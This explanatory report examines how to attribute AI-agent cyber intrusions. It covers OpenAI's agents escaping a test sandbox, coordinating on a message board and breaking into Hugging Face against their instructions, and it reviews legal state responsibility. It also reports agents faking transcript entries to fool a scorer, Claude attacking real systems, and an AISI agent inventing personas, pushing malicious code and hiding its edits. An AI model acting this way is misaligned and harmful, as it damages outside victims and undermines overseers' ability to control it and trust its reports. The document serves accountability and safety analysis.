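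OpenAI's admission was more believable because it harmed the company, which named itself before the public knew who was responsible. But Hugging Face already had the hostname and might have identified OpenAI without its help. Admitting an accident is also less damaging than admitting a theft. Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity professor, warned in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* that AI companies have an incentive to show how capable their models are. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether this and similar incidents were publicity stunts. A stunt is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI disclosed in August, which included warnings its staff had failed to act on.

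### What the outside reviewers could check

At first the public had little evidence beyond OpenAI's own account. Fortune (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions two days after the announcement. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, gave the first independent account of the agents' instructions and reasoning. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the review with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

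The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw in the program they were testing.

The reviewers could also trace the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July an agent with an impossible task came across a restricted dataset there and posted on the message board that credentials were needed. The next day another agent found working credentials. On 11 July hundreds more agents dropped other projects to join. METR's account of these decisions contains no human instruction to attack Hugging Face.

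To test whether the transcripts were complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. Even a 1 per cent gap would leave 700 of the 70,000 messages unaccounted for, so a person posing as an agent could in theory have slipped in an order. Nothing suggests that anyone did, and the transcripts should show agents reacting to such a message. The transcripts also match the victim's evidence on at least one point. They show agents losing access on 13 July, when Hugging Face says it shut them out.

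The review had serious limits. OpenAI supplied all the data, and the reviewers could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says it cut nothing important beyond what the report notes. The reviewers admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outside reviewers affected some of their decisions about the text.

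The agents had faked entries for commands or their results in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. The reviewers found only small, obvious tests of a method for fooling the scoring program, but they might have missed subtler fakes. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of them. They noticed errors in its work but no lies, and could not rule lies out.

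The reviewers could not run the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. That gap matters most for judging intent, because an operator could train a model to attack certain kinds of target and then give it harmless instructions. OpenAI says that it trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that a training run that contributed to the model had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating. This could explain the attack even if nobody intended it, but outsiders have not checked the training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to examine such data and run the models involved.

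At about 1:30 a.m. (UTC) on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. They came from two batches with different start times, so a simple time limit is unlikely to be the cause. METR suspects that some outside process ended them but does not know what it was. It could have been an automatic failure, which would not implicate anyone, but if a person stopped the agents because of what they were doing, somebody at OpenAI knew about the attack a week before the company says it found out.

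The review therefore supports OpenAI's claim without proving it. To fake the evidence, OpenAI would have had to invent over a thousand long transcripts that matched the message board and records the victim already held, but it could more easily have hidden a purpose in the model's training.

### The warning in June

OpenAI had reason to expect trouble. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted staff to agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found agents using a shared server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

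On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded that server. The next day, responders found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline. They removed shared credentials, blocked known weaknesses and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later. The company says the leaders handling the July response had not understood the message board's significance.

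This history is evidence of negligence, and OpenAI would struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a breakout. It is also slight evidence against intent, because a company that wanted its agents to escape would have had no reason to close their route out. A model can act without orders even if its operator ignored good reasons to stop it, and the law treats carelessness differently from a deliberate attack.

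### The dispute over the word "rogue"

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributes the word "rogue" to OpenAI, but OpenAI's written announcement does not contain it. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, rejected the word in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, saying, "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Buckley compared the model to a dog that fetches a ball from the park because its owner left the garden gate open.

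Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means behaviour far beyond what OpenAI intended. The models were rogue in that sense, but Hobbhahn did not claim that they had developed malicious goals, so much of the dispute is about vocabulary.

Hobbhahn and Buckley disagree about whether the task covered the attack. METR's evidence favours Hobbhahn, because the instructions limited each agent to one flaw in one program. The agents also described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in some of their recorded reasoning. But Buckley is right that people designed the test, relaxed the controls and underestimated the models. An accused government might use the word "rogue" to distract from such decisions.

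### Other incidents that summer

Tests that went wrong also affected organizations other than Hugging Face. The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, it described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped a sandbox and posted to the programming site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Other operators then reported their own incidents.

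| Who ran the test | How the agents reached the internet | What they did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They broke out of a closed system | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic, with the testing company Irregular | Somebody had set up the system wrongly | Broke into three organisations' systems | Anthropic, searching its old logs |
| Irregular, testing OpenAI's models | Somebody had set up the system wrongly | Broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional target | Irregular |
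| The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) | The institute allowed it | Tried to get malicious code into a real software project | The institute's security monitoring |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found six in which Claude had attacked real systems. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic therefore had little reason to fear that these victims would expose it, which makes its admission more convincing than OpenAI's in that respect.

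Even an honest operator may not know everything its models have done. Anthropic's first search missed an intrusion from January, and the company eventually scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Its explanation also changed. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment problem, partly because Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access. After the wider search, its greatest concern was one model's reckless behaviour, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports. OpenAI's account of its agents' motive also needed correcting, so investigators should be slower to accept an operator's first explanation of why a model acted than its account of what the model did.

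The case at AISI, a British government body, is the closest to an accident at a state laboratory. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs, in ten of which agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The volunteer could easily have taken this for the work of a human spy, and an investigator who managed to trace it would have traced it to the British government.

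AISI ended the runs within an hour of its security alert, told GitHub what had happened and published its findings. It also admitted that it had not told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet. OpenAI (2026), whose model took two of the 19 actions, adds that the instructions did list which networks the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits.

These incidents make later claims about rogue models more believable, but they do not give a single accident rate. Anthropic's first search found an attack on a real system in about one run in 23,500, while AISI found unauthorised actions in about one in 12. The tests differed in their tasks, models and internet access. All of them also set agents a hacking task with weakened safeguards, so they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary office assistant would attack a stranger. Outsiders also cannot assume that operators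 report every case. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events.

### What to ask a less cooperative operator

Investigators should begin with the full instructions. These include the task, any standing rules, how the operator scored success and every message the agent received from people or other agents during the run. A narrow instruction makes the claim easier to test because investigators can see where the agent departed from its task. A broad one, such as "reduce the region's fuel exports", could cover many kinds of attack. Investigators also need the training records, in case the operator trained the model to do something the instructions don't mention.

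An operator can write an innocent-looking instruction after the attack, so investigators should compare it with logs held by others, such as the victim, a cloud company or an outside model provider. In the OpenAI case, one of the leading agents named itself PHASEONE10841 after its test task, and other agents used that name in their messages. An invented task would have to fit many such details. Outside logs are a better record of agents' actions than of their instructions, but investigators can use them to expose a false instruction that doesn't fit those actions.

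If the operator hands over the model, investigators can rerun the task and see whether the behaviour recurs. The rarer the behaviour, the more runs they need. If a model attacks outsiders in one run out of 23,500, then 1,000 runs have only about a 4 per cent chance of showing it, and investigators would need about 70,000 for a 95 per cent chance. At AISI's rate of one in 12, about 36 runs would give the same chance. Investigators also have to reproduce the original conditions. The attack on Hugging Face arose from contact among hundreds of agents, and tests of one agent at a time might never have produced it.

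A successful rerun shows that the model can attack without a direct order, but the operator may have trained it to do so. To look for such training, investigators could give the agents a task that allows cheating by breaking into any of ten simulated organisations, one of which resembles the victim. If the agents strongly prefer that one when it is no easier to enter or more useful than the others, somebody may have taught them to target it.

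Investigators should then ask who benefited. OpenAI gained no obvious advantage from what its agents took, and the agents could not even improve their scores. If the operator did not want the attack, nobody there should have used the stolen files. A canary in one of those files might reveal any such use.

The timing of the operator's decision to stop the agents also matters. OpenAI stopped the tests after its own alert on 19 July, before it had confirmed the link to Hugging Face, and halted all work on the main model on 25 July. Those steps were expensive, but they came after Hugging Face had ended the intrusion on 13 July, and a guilty operator can also stop an attack once it has what it wants. Stopping the agents and warning the victim before gaining anything from the attack is much better evidence of an accident.

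### A state laboratory that offers no logs

Suppose AI agents break into the network of the port's fuel terminal and shut down its pumps. The port traces them to a state laboratory in the neighbouring country. The laboratory apologises and says that its model escaped during a security test, but refuses to release any logs because they are secret.

The refusal is weak evidence of guilt. If half of honest state laboratories and 95 per cent of guilty ones would refuse, a refusal multiplies the odds of guilt by only 1.9. The port's investigators can still look for evidence that the laboratory does not control.

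| Question | Where the port can look | What would count against the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| What was the task? | Notes and messages that the agents left on outside computers | Plans for the terminal that predate the supposed escape |
| How did the agents choose the port? | Other organisations' records of contact from the same servers | The agents went straight to the port |
| What did they do inside? | The terminal's own logs | They ignored files that could help with a test and went to the pump controls |
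| Who benefited? | Later use of stolen files; the neighbour's dealings with the port | Stolen plans turn up with the neighbour's navy |
| Who stopped them? | The times at which activity ended at the port and elsewhere | They carried on after the laboratory said it had shut them down |

The choice of target needs a believable explanation. Hugging Face hosted data related to the test, but a fuel terminal probably has nothing that would help an agent pass a test. An agent can still reach an unrelated victim by accident. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that could not find its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one of them. If the laboratory's agents did the same, thousands of organisations should have traces of the scan, and the terminal should have been among the easier targets to break into.

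A guilty laboratory could scan thousands of organisations as cover, so the agents' actions inside the terminal are stronger evidence than the scanning. An agent looking for a hidden file has little reason to shut down pumps. But agents can cause damage unintentionally, as OpenAI's did when they overloaded its server. Investigators should therefore check whether the pumps failed under heavy traffic or stopped because the agents found the right controls and sent valid commands.

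The laboratory could answer some of these questions without publishing secrets by letting a neutral examiner read the model's instructions and rerun the model on site. AISI showed that a government body can disclose a good deal about such an accident, although a military laboratory has more to keep secret.

If the agents went straight to the port, sent valid shutdown commands and took nothing useful for a test, the laboratory's story would be implausible unless the laboratory produced records to support it. If hundreds of unconnected organisations reported the same intruder, and the pumps had failed because the traffic overloaded them, the port could reasonably believe the story even without the laboratory's logs.

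## What each excuse changes in law

The port's government may never find out whether the laboratory's agents escaped or somebody sent them. It may have a legal claim either way, because a state can be responsible for harm it did not intend.

Factual attribution establishes who did what, for example that a naval crew launched the drone. Legal attribution makes the crew's launch an act of the state. States act only through people, so legal rules determine whose conduct counts as the state's. The state is responsible if the act also breached an obligation it owed to another state.

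Most of the rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of their content as binding custom.

| Article | Rule | Example from the port |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | What a state's organs do, including its armed forces, is the state's own conduct | The navy launched the drone |
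| 7 | This holds even if the organ exceeded its authority or disobeyed instructions | A captain launched it against orders |
| 8 | Private people's conduct is the state's if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control | The navy told a militia to launch it |
| 11 | A state takes on conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own | The government embraces a militia's attack the next day |
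| 23 | Force majeure excuses a breach if an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, made compliance materially impossible | Lightning destroyed the drone's controls and it drifted across the border |

### The five denials

If "not ours" is true, the neighbour is not responsible for the strike, but it may be responsible for letting it happen. In 1946 mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice never established who had laid them. It still held Albania responsible, because Albania watched the strait so closely that it must have known about the mines, yet it had warned nobody. A state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state is often called due diligence. If strangers launched the drone from a forest across the border, the port would have to show what the neighbour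 knew and what it could have done. Governments disagree about whether this duty covers harm from hacking.

A claim of theft has a similar effect. The thief's attack is not an act of the owner state, but a state whose navy knew an armed drone was loose on its territory and told nobody would be in much the same position as Albania in the Corfu Channel case. If a rival state hijacked the drone, the rival is responsible for how it used the drone. The owner could plead force majeure, but Article 23 rules this out for a state that helped to cause the situation or accepted the risk of it, so weak security could defeat the plea.

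A state that claims a malfunction accepts that the act was its own and needs an excuse for it. The International Law Commission's commentary on force majeure gives the example of a state aircraft that enters foreign airspace because of damage or loss of control. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, distinguishes a mechanical failure, which usually counts as force majeure, from a design fault that the state overlooked. Such a fault may mean the state failed in its duty to review new weapons. India would have struggled to plead force majeure for the missile that hit Pakistan, because its own inquiry blamed the crew. Even a successful plea leaves open whether the state must pay for the damage.

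"Acted without orders" changes very little when a person disobeyed. In 1929 an arbitral tribunal held Mexico responsible for soldiers who killed Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman, after failing to extort money from him. The soldiers had worn uniforms and used an army barracks, so they appeared to be acting for the state. Samuli Haataja, in a chapter of Liivoja and Väljataga's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (2021), applies the rule to an official who secretly uses a government cyber weapon against a competitor of the family business. A purely private act would fall outside Article 7, but using servers that others associate with the government would probably make the attack look official.

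Blaming a proxy is a state's best legal defence. In 1986 the ICJ ruled on American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It held that American help with financing, choosing targets and planning did not make the rebels' abuses American acts, because the United States lacked "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. It also found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the rebels. A state that successfully blames its proxy may therefore still face a lesser charge for supporting it.

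An AI agent could strengthen this defence. In a 2007 case about genocide in Bosnia, the ICJ required instructions for each operation in which violations occurred, not just for the group's overall activities. If the navy tells a militia to burn the port's terminal, it does not matter whether the militia uses people or an agent. If the navy tells the militia only to cut the region's fuel exports, and the militia's agent picks the port, the navy's responsibility is less clear because, as Haataja notes, the law is uncertain about how specific instructions must be. James Crawford, who oversaw the final years of drafting the Articles, thought that open-ended instructions could cover acts incidental to the task. On that view, the navy would probably still be responsible.

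A state can lose the defence by adopting the attack as its own afterwards. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders approved the occupation and decided to continue it, and the ICJ treated the occupation as Iran's own act from then on. Praise alone would probably not have been enough.

Similar rules apply to private developers. In Haataja's example, a state's law empowers a company to carry out a cyberattack, and the company's software spreads further than anyone intended. The state is responsible for the extra damage, but not for ransomware the company adds for its own profit. A company that only sells a model to the public does not act for the state. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into a foreign ministry, the United States would not have been responsible just because the company is American.

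### When no person chose the target

The rules on disobedience assume that a person disobeyed. Pacholska reports that a few scholars think a state is responsible for what a fully autonomous machine does only if the state has direct and effective control over it.

Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, rejects this conclusion. Gaeta argues that the person who uses an autonomous weapon carries out the attack, even if the weapon hits something they did not mean to hit. When armed forces use such a weapon, what it does is also an act of their state. Gaeta warns that any other view would make it nearly impossible to establish that states had violated the laws of war.

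Malik and colleagues point out that the opposing view may mistakenly apply the effective-control test to a state's own military. That test comes from the Nicaragua case and is used to decide when outsiders act for a state. A military cyber unit is already part of the state, so nobody has to prove that it controlled each step its agent took. Gaeta's conclusion is therefore convincing for any weapon that a state's own forces launch.

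Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, argues that a state can also be responsible before anyone uses the weapon, if it develops or buys a system without making sure the design complies with international law. If the navy bought a drone whose software could not tell a fuel terminal from a warship, the port could base a claim on the purchase, even if the crew did nothing wrong that night. Boutin adds that besides paying, a responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct and offer guarantees against a repeat, so the port could ask the navy to ground similar drones.

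Pacholska uses a hypothetical case to test where responsibility lies. Villagers carrying machetes flee from an armed group at night and run towards a foreign army's base. In the first version, the base's defence system flags them as a threat, human sentries wrongly confirm it, and the commander orders fire. In the second, the system fires without human approval. Pacholska thinks the second version breaches the laws of war because nobody did everything feasible to check the target. The wrongful act is the commander's decision to use such a system, and the state is responsible for its commander's actions.

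This solution can be unfair to a commander whose weapon had passed its legal review and malfunctioned in conditions like those of its tests. Pacholska therefore suggests treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state, much like its organs. The proposal covers only weapons that can change their own rules of operation beyond a preset framework, and Pacholska regarded such weapons as hypothetical in 2022. It builds on a 1949 opinion in which the ICJ defined an agent as any person through whom an organisation acts. Pacholska presents the proposal as a possible change in the law, and it would give the machine no rights or duties.

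The change would let a victim establish the state's responsibility without blaming a commander. It would not settle every case, because some obligations depend on intent and it is unclear what would count as a weapon's intent.

### Whether a breach requires intent

Under the Articles, a state's intention matters only if the obligation includes a mental element. Haataja notes that a state can violate another state's sovereignty without intending to. In peacetime, the neighbour therefore could not defeat the port's claim merely by saying that it lost control of its drone.

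The same excuse could succeed in wartime. Armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, and lawyers disagree about whether a mistaken attack on civilians breaches that rule. In 2005 a commission judging claims from the Eritrea-Ethiopia war found considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property. It did not hold Eritrea responsible for that damage, because the evidence did not suggest that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully.

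Pacholska concludes that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach, whether the wrong information came from an AI system or from sentries. This gap in responsibility existed before AI, but autonomy may widen it in practice. An army can blame a deliberate attack on a machine error, and investigators may need the machine's logs to show that the claimed mistake was neither honest nor reasonable.

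*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) proposes treaty wording to limit such excuses. A state would be responsible for harm that its autonomous cyber system caused while acting within its authorisation, even if no person chose the target. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to show both that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits and that people had enough control over the system when they deployed it.

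They measure control with a score from 0 to 1, based on how well the state can understand, predict, override, interrupt in time and audit the system. The score has to exceed

threshold = 0.7π + 0.3(1 − 1/R)

where π is the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian, and R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to harm. With R set at 15, a purely civilian target such as the port's terminal gives 0.7 + 0.28 = 0.98. Even the well-governed imaginary system in the paper scores only 0.91. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights and the value of R as illustrative.

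The proposal's wording covers only harm within the terms of the authorisation, so it leaves out a rogue model that exceeds them. This is a larger problem than the proposal's numbers, because Article 7 already makes a state responsible when its organs exceed their authority. The proposal could therefore make this excuse easier for a state to use than it is now.

### Self-defence against an accident

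One scenario in the legal literature concerns how far an honest mistake can excuse a state in peacetime. A state deploys underwater vehicles that fire missiles when they detect an attack. The vehicles have passed the military's standard tests. Two foreign warships cross the state's coastal waters under the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships pass through if they threaten no one. The vehicles mistake the warships for attackers and sink both.

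The owner cannot show that it was acting in self-defence against a real attack. Its use of force is unlawful on a strict reading of the UN Charter, but a more lenient reading excuses an honest and reasonable mistake. The United States suggested something similar to the lenient reading after one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and several other governments seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively suggested limiting the excuse to instant reactions to an apparent threat.

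A vehicle cannot be honest or reasonable, so a court would have to judge the people who built, tested and deployed it. The court could ask whether they used good training data, ran realistic trials, tried to hack the vehicle, and tested it against other countries' machines. The owner holds the records, so it should have to prove that it took enough care. The excuse looks weak in this scenario because warships often pass through foreign waters, so the tests should have included them.

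Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a victim state's right of self-defence if an "armed attack" occurs, but it is unclear whether an accident can be one. In the Oil Platforms case of 2003, the ICJ noted that nobody had proved that a mine that hit an American-flagged tanker in the Persian Gulf was intended to harm that tanker or other American ships. This suggests that intent matters, although a government under fire has to decide whether to strike back before it can know what the other side intended.

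The victim may not need to establish intent to decide whether it can use force, because force in self-defence must be necessary. Self-defence allows a state to stop or repel an attack but not to punish one. If the owner quickly explains the error and switches off its vehicles, the victim has nothing left to repel. If the vehicles keep firing and the owner cannot stop them, the victim has a strong case for destroying them. In the port, the drone had exploded hours before the neighbour admitted owning it, so a strike on the neighbour's navy would be hard to justify unless there was good reason to expect another attack.

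### Proof, and retaliation against the wrong state

International courts have no single standard of proof, but the ICJ requires stronger evidence for graver charges. In the Bosnian case it required "fully conclusive" evidence. Evidence that would persuade most investigators can fall short of this. In the Oil Platforms case, the United States said Iran had laid a mine that damaged one of its warships. Other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching Iranian ones, evidence the court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

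The Corfu Channel judgment is more helpful to a victim whose evidence is on the other side's territory. Because Albania controlled the area, the court let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided that evidence left no room for reasonable doubt. A port without access to a laboratory's logs could ask for the same treatment. But when Britain withheld its own naval orders, citing secrecy, the court declined to draw conclusions from the refusal. The laboratory could cite that part of the judgment to defend withholding the logs.

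Few victims reach the ICJ, which can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. They can instead take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the responsible state stop its wrongful act or repair the harm. For example, the port's government might suspend a trade treaty with the neighbour. Countermeasures may not involve force, and the victim normally has to demand compliance first.

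A government that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks international law, even if it acted in good faith. If the port's investigators identify the machine, then its operator, then the operator's sponsor, and are 90 per cent sure of each step assuming the earlier ones are right, the government still has about a 27 per cent chance of punishing an innocent state. Expelling diplomats is safer because it is lawful even if the accusation is wrong.

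### Three levels of legal proof

Malik and colleagues propose a separate legal test for each of their three findings and apply the tests to Stuxnet, NotPetya and Volt Typhoon. Stuxnet damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and became public in 2010. NotPetya was a destructive malware attack in 2017. Volt Typhoon, which the US government blames on China, is a campaign that gained long-term access to American infrastructure.

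| Level | What investigators must show | Stuxnet | NotPetya | Volt Typhoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Several independent clues agree that a system under the state's control carried out the operation | Strong | Resolved | Weak |
| Operational | A record identifies the unit or commander that configured and activated the system | Not met | Undocumented | Undocumented |
| Command | The commander knew or should have known what kind of acts it would carry out, and took no reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones | Not met | Undocumented | Unresolvable |

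The operational test is stricter than Article 4, under which a victim needs to show only that some organ of the state carried out the attack. The six Russian officers charged over Olympic Destroyer also face US charges over NotPetya. If the prosecutors' evidence is sound, Russia is responsible under Article 4 even if nobody finds the authorisation record. The technical evidence varies in quality. For NotPetya, Malik and colleagues cite as one clue the reuse of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool that anyone can download.

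Autonomy helps the accused more at the command level, which concerns a person's criminal guilt. In the 2004 appeal of the Bosnian Croat general Tihomir Blaškić, judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that command responsibility requires the superior to have had information that gave notice of the crimes, not just awareness of some risk. An agent working at machine speed may do its damage before any such information exists. The International Criminal Court's "should have known" standard for military commanders is broader, but Malik and colleagues accept that it may not close the gap.

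### When a company's agent breaks in

A company cannot rely on a state's legal position, but it may benefit from the same difficulty in proving a guilty mind. The main US computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally. The law firm Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) considers three ways in which an agent might do so:

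- If the user told the agent to break in, the agent is just a tool and the user's intent is clear.
- If the user gave a broad instruction to an agent with known hacking skills, a court may ask how foreseeable the break-in was.
- If neither the developer nor the operator could reasonably have expected the break-in, prosecutors would struggle to prove a crime.

When the firm published its analysis in July 2026, no court had decided a case on criminal liability for autonomous hacking under the Act.

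An operator cannot always escape liability by avoiding the facts, because American courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. The Supreme Court's test is demanding, however. The defendant must have believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided learning it. Alston & Bird think that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could count against an operator. On the public evidence, OpenAI's response to the warnings before the Hugging Face break-in looks more like carelessness than wilful blindness.

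Civil claims are easier to bring. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity under the same Act because Perplexity's AI browser kept entering customers' password-protected Amazon accounts after Amazon had forbidden it. Although the customers had consented, a judge found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during an appeal. The judge focused on Amazon's withdrawal of permission, not on whether a person had directed each visit. This reasoning is less useful when an agent escapes without its operator's knowledge.

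California has gone further: defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape civil liability solely because it acted autonomously. The victim of an escaped agent would still have to prove the rest of its case, but a negligence claim does not require proof that anyone intended the break-in. The claim would depend on what the company knew about the agent, which precautions it took and how it responded to warnings.

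## Weighing the evidence and deciding whether to accuse

A court may never hear the port's claim, but the port's government still has to decide, perhaps within days, whether to accuse its neighbour. By then it may have some evidence that the attack was ordered and some that it was an accident. Its investigators need a way to combine this evidence, and its ministers need to decide how sure they have to be before they act.

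### Comparing the explanations

A clue helps investigators choose between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other. Using Bayes' rule, they multiply the initial probability of each explanation by the chance of seeing the clue if that explanation were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose six drones reached the port that night instead of one, and all flew into the fuel terminal. The neighbour admits they belonged to its navy, which leaves three explanations: an ordered attack, a hijacking and a malfunction.

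| | Ordered attack | Hijacking | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the drones converge on one target | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| **Probability after the convergence** | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Chance that the navy then offers complete logs | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Probability after the offer** | 0.44 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| **Probability after the offer, if logs are easy to fake** | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

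The three products for the convergence are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. They add up to 0.35, and 0.30 divided by 0.35 is about 0.86.

The offer of logs then cuts the probability of an ordered attack to about 0.44, because a guilty navy would rarely risk making that offer. The last row assumes that the navy could easily fake its logs. A guilty navy would then offer them with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.05, and the probability of an ordered attack would stay at about 0.86.

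The result therefore depends heavily on how often a guilty navy would make the offer. With the other figures unchanged, the probability of an ordered attack stays above 0.8 if a guilty navy would do so more than about one time in four. The port's investigators should find out how hard the logs would be to fake, and they should try to get them soon, since an offer that never produces any logs is weak evidence.

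The result also depends on the starting probabilities. If the navy's drones had often strayed before, investigators might have begun with 0.1 for an ordered attack, 0.1 for a hijacking and 0.8 for a malfunction. The convergence would then have raised the probability of an ordered attack only to 0.46.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses a mathematical model to show how attackers can exploit these starting beliefs. In the model, several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only an imperfect clue to who struck. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after any attack and suspects the others less. A country with a long record of hacking therefore lets others attack at lower risk. It is also a tempting country to imitate in a false-flag attack.

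Baliga and colleagues also describe a real case in which the wrong attacker was blamed. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the US Defense Department discovered that hackers were taking sensitive data from its networks. The attacks appeared to come from Abu Dhabi. The department first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

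### Counting a clue twice, or leaving out the true explanation

Bayes' rule gives a misleading answer if investigators treat related clues as independent. Suppose they have already counted the convergence of the six drones, and then count the drones' shared last ten kilometres as a separate clue with the same likelihoods. The probability of an ordered attack rises from 0.86 to 0.95. But drones that hit the same target will often share the end of their route, so the second clue adds very little. Investigators should instead estimate how likely the second clue is under each explanation, given the first. Similarly, they should count five newspaper reports that rely on the same official as one piece of evidence.

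The problem also arises when investigators compare several attacks. *ARCANE* (2026) describes a way to use Bayesian updating to build a profile of an attacker's behaviour from signals collected in successive campaigns, giving older evidence less weight. Confidence comes from consistency across campaigns rather than from any single clue. That is sensible if the campaigns provide independent evidence, but a forger who imitates the same group every time would also look consistent.

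A calculation covers only the explanations that someone has listed. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. For an AI-run intrusion, the list of explanations should include a security test that went wrong.

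### How sure a government needs to be

Let W be the cost of accusing an innocent party, and S the cost of staying silent about a guilty one. If the probability of guilt is p, an accusation has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W and silence has an expected cost of p × S. An accusation is the better choice if

p > W / (W + S)

If a wrong accusation does four times as much harm as wrongly staying silent, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.8. The port should then accuse its neighbour of ordering the attack if the probability is 0.86, but not if it is 0.44. The defender in Baliga and colleagues' model uses the same rule to decide whether to retaliate.

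W includes the damage to relations with an innocent neighbour and the loss of credibility the next time the port accuses anyone. S includes the risk that a guilty neighbour that escapes blame will attack again. Both depend on the response, as these invented ratios illustrate.

| Response | W compared with S | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Private question to the neighbour | One quarter | 0.2 |
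| Public accusation | 4 times | 0.8 |
| Sanctions | 9 times | 0.9 |
| Military strike | 99 times | 0.99 |

A military strike needs the strongest evidence because a mistake could kill innocent people and start a war. The port can withdraw a false accusation and lift sanctions, but it can't undo a strike. Even the higher figure in the drone example, 0.86, is far too low to justify one.

The threshold falls if silence becomes more dangerous. If the port expects another attack, and S is therefore ten times as large, the threshold for a strike drops from 0.99 to about 0.91. Frightened or angry ministers may exaggerate S, so it helps to discuss the possible harms before a crisis. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI system's escape from human control should trigger an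 emergency response.

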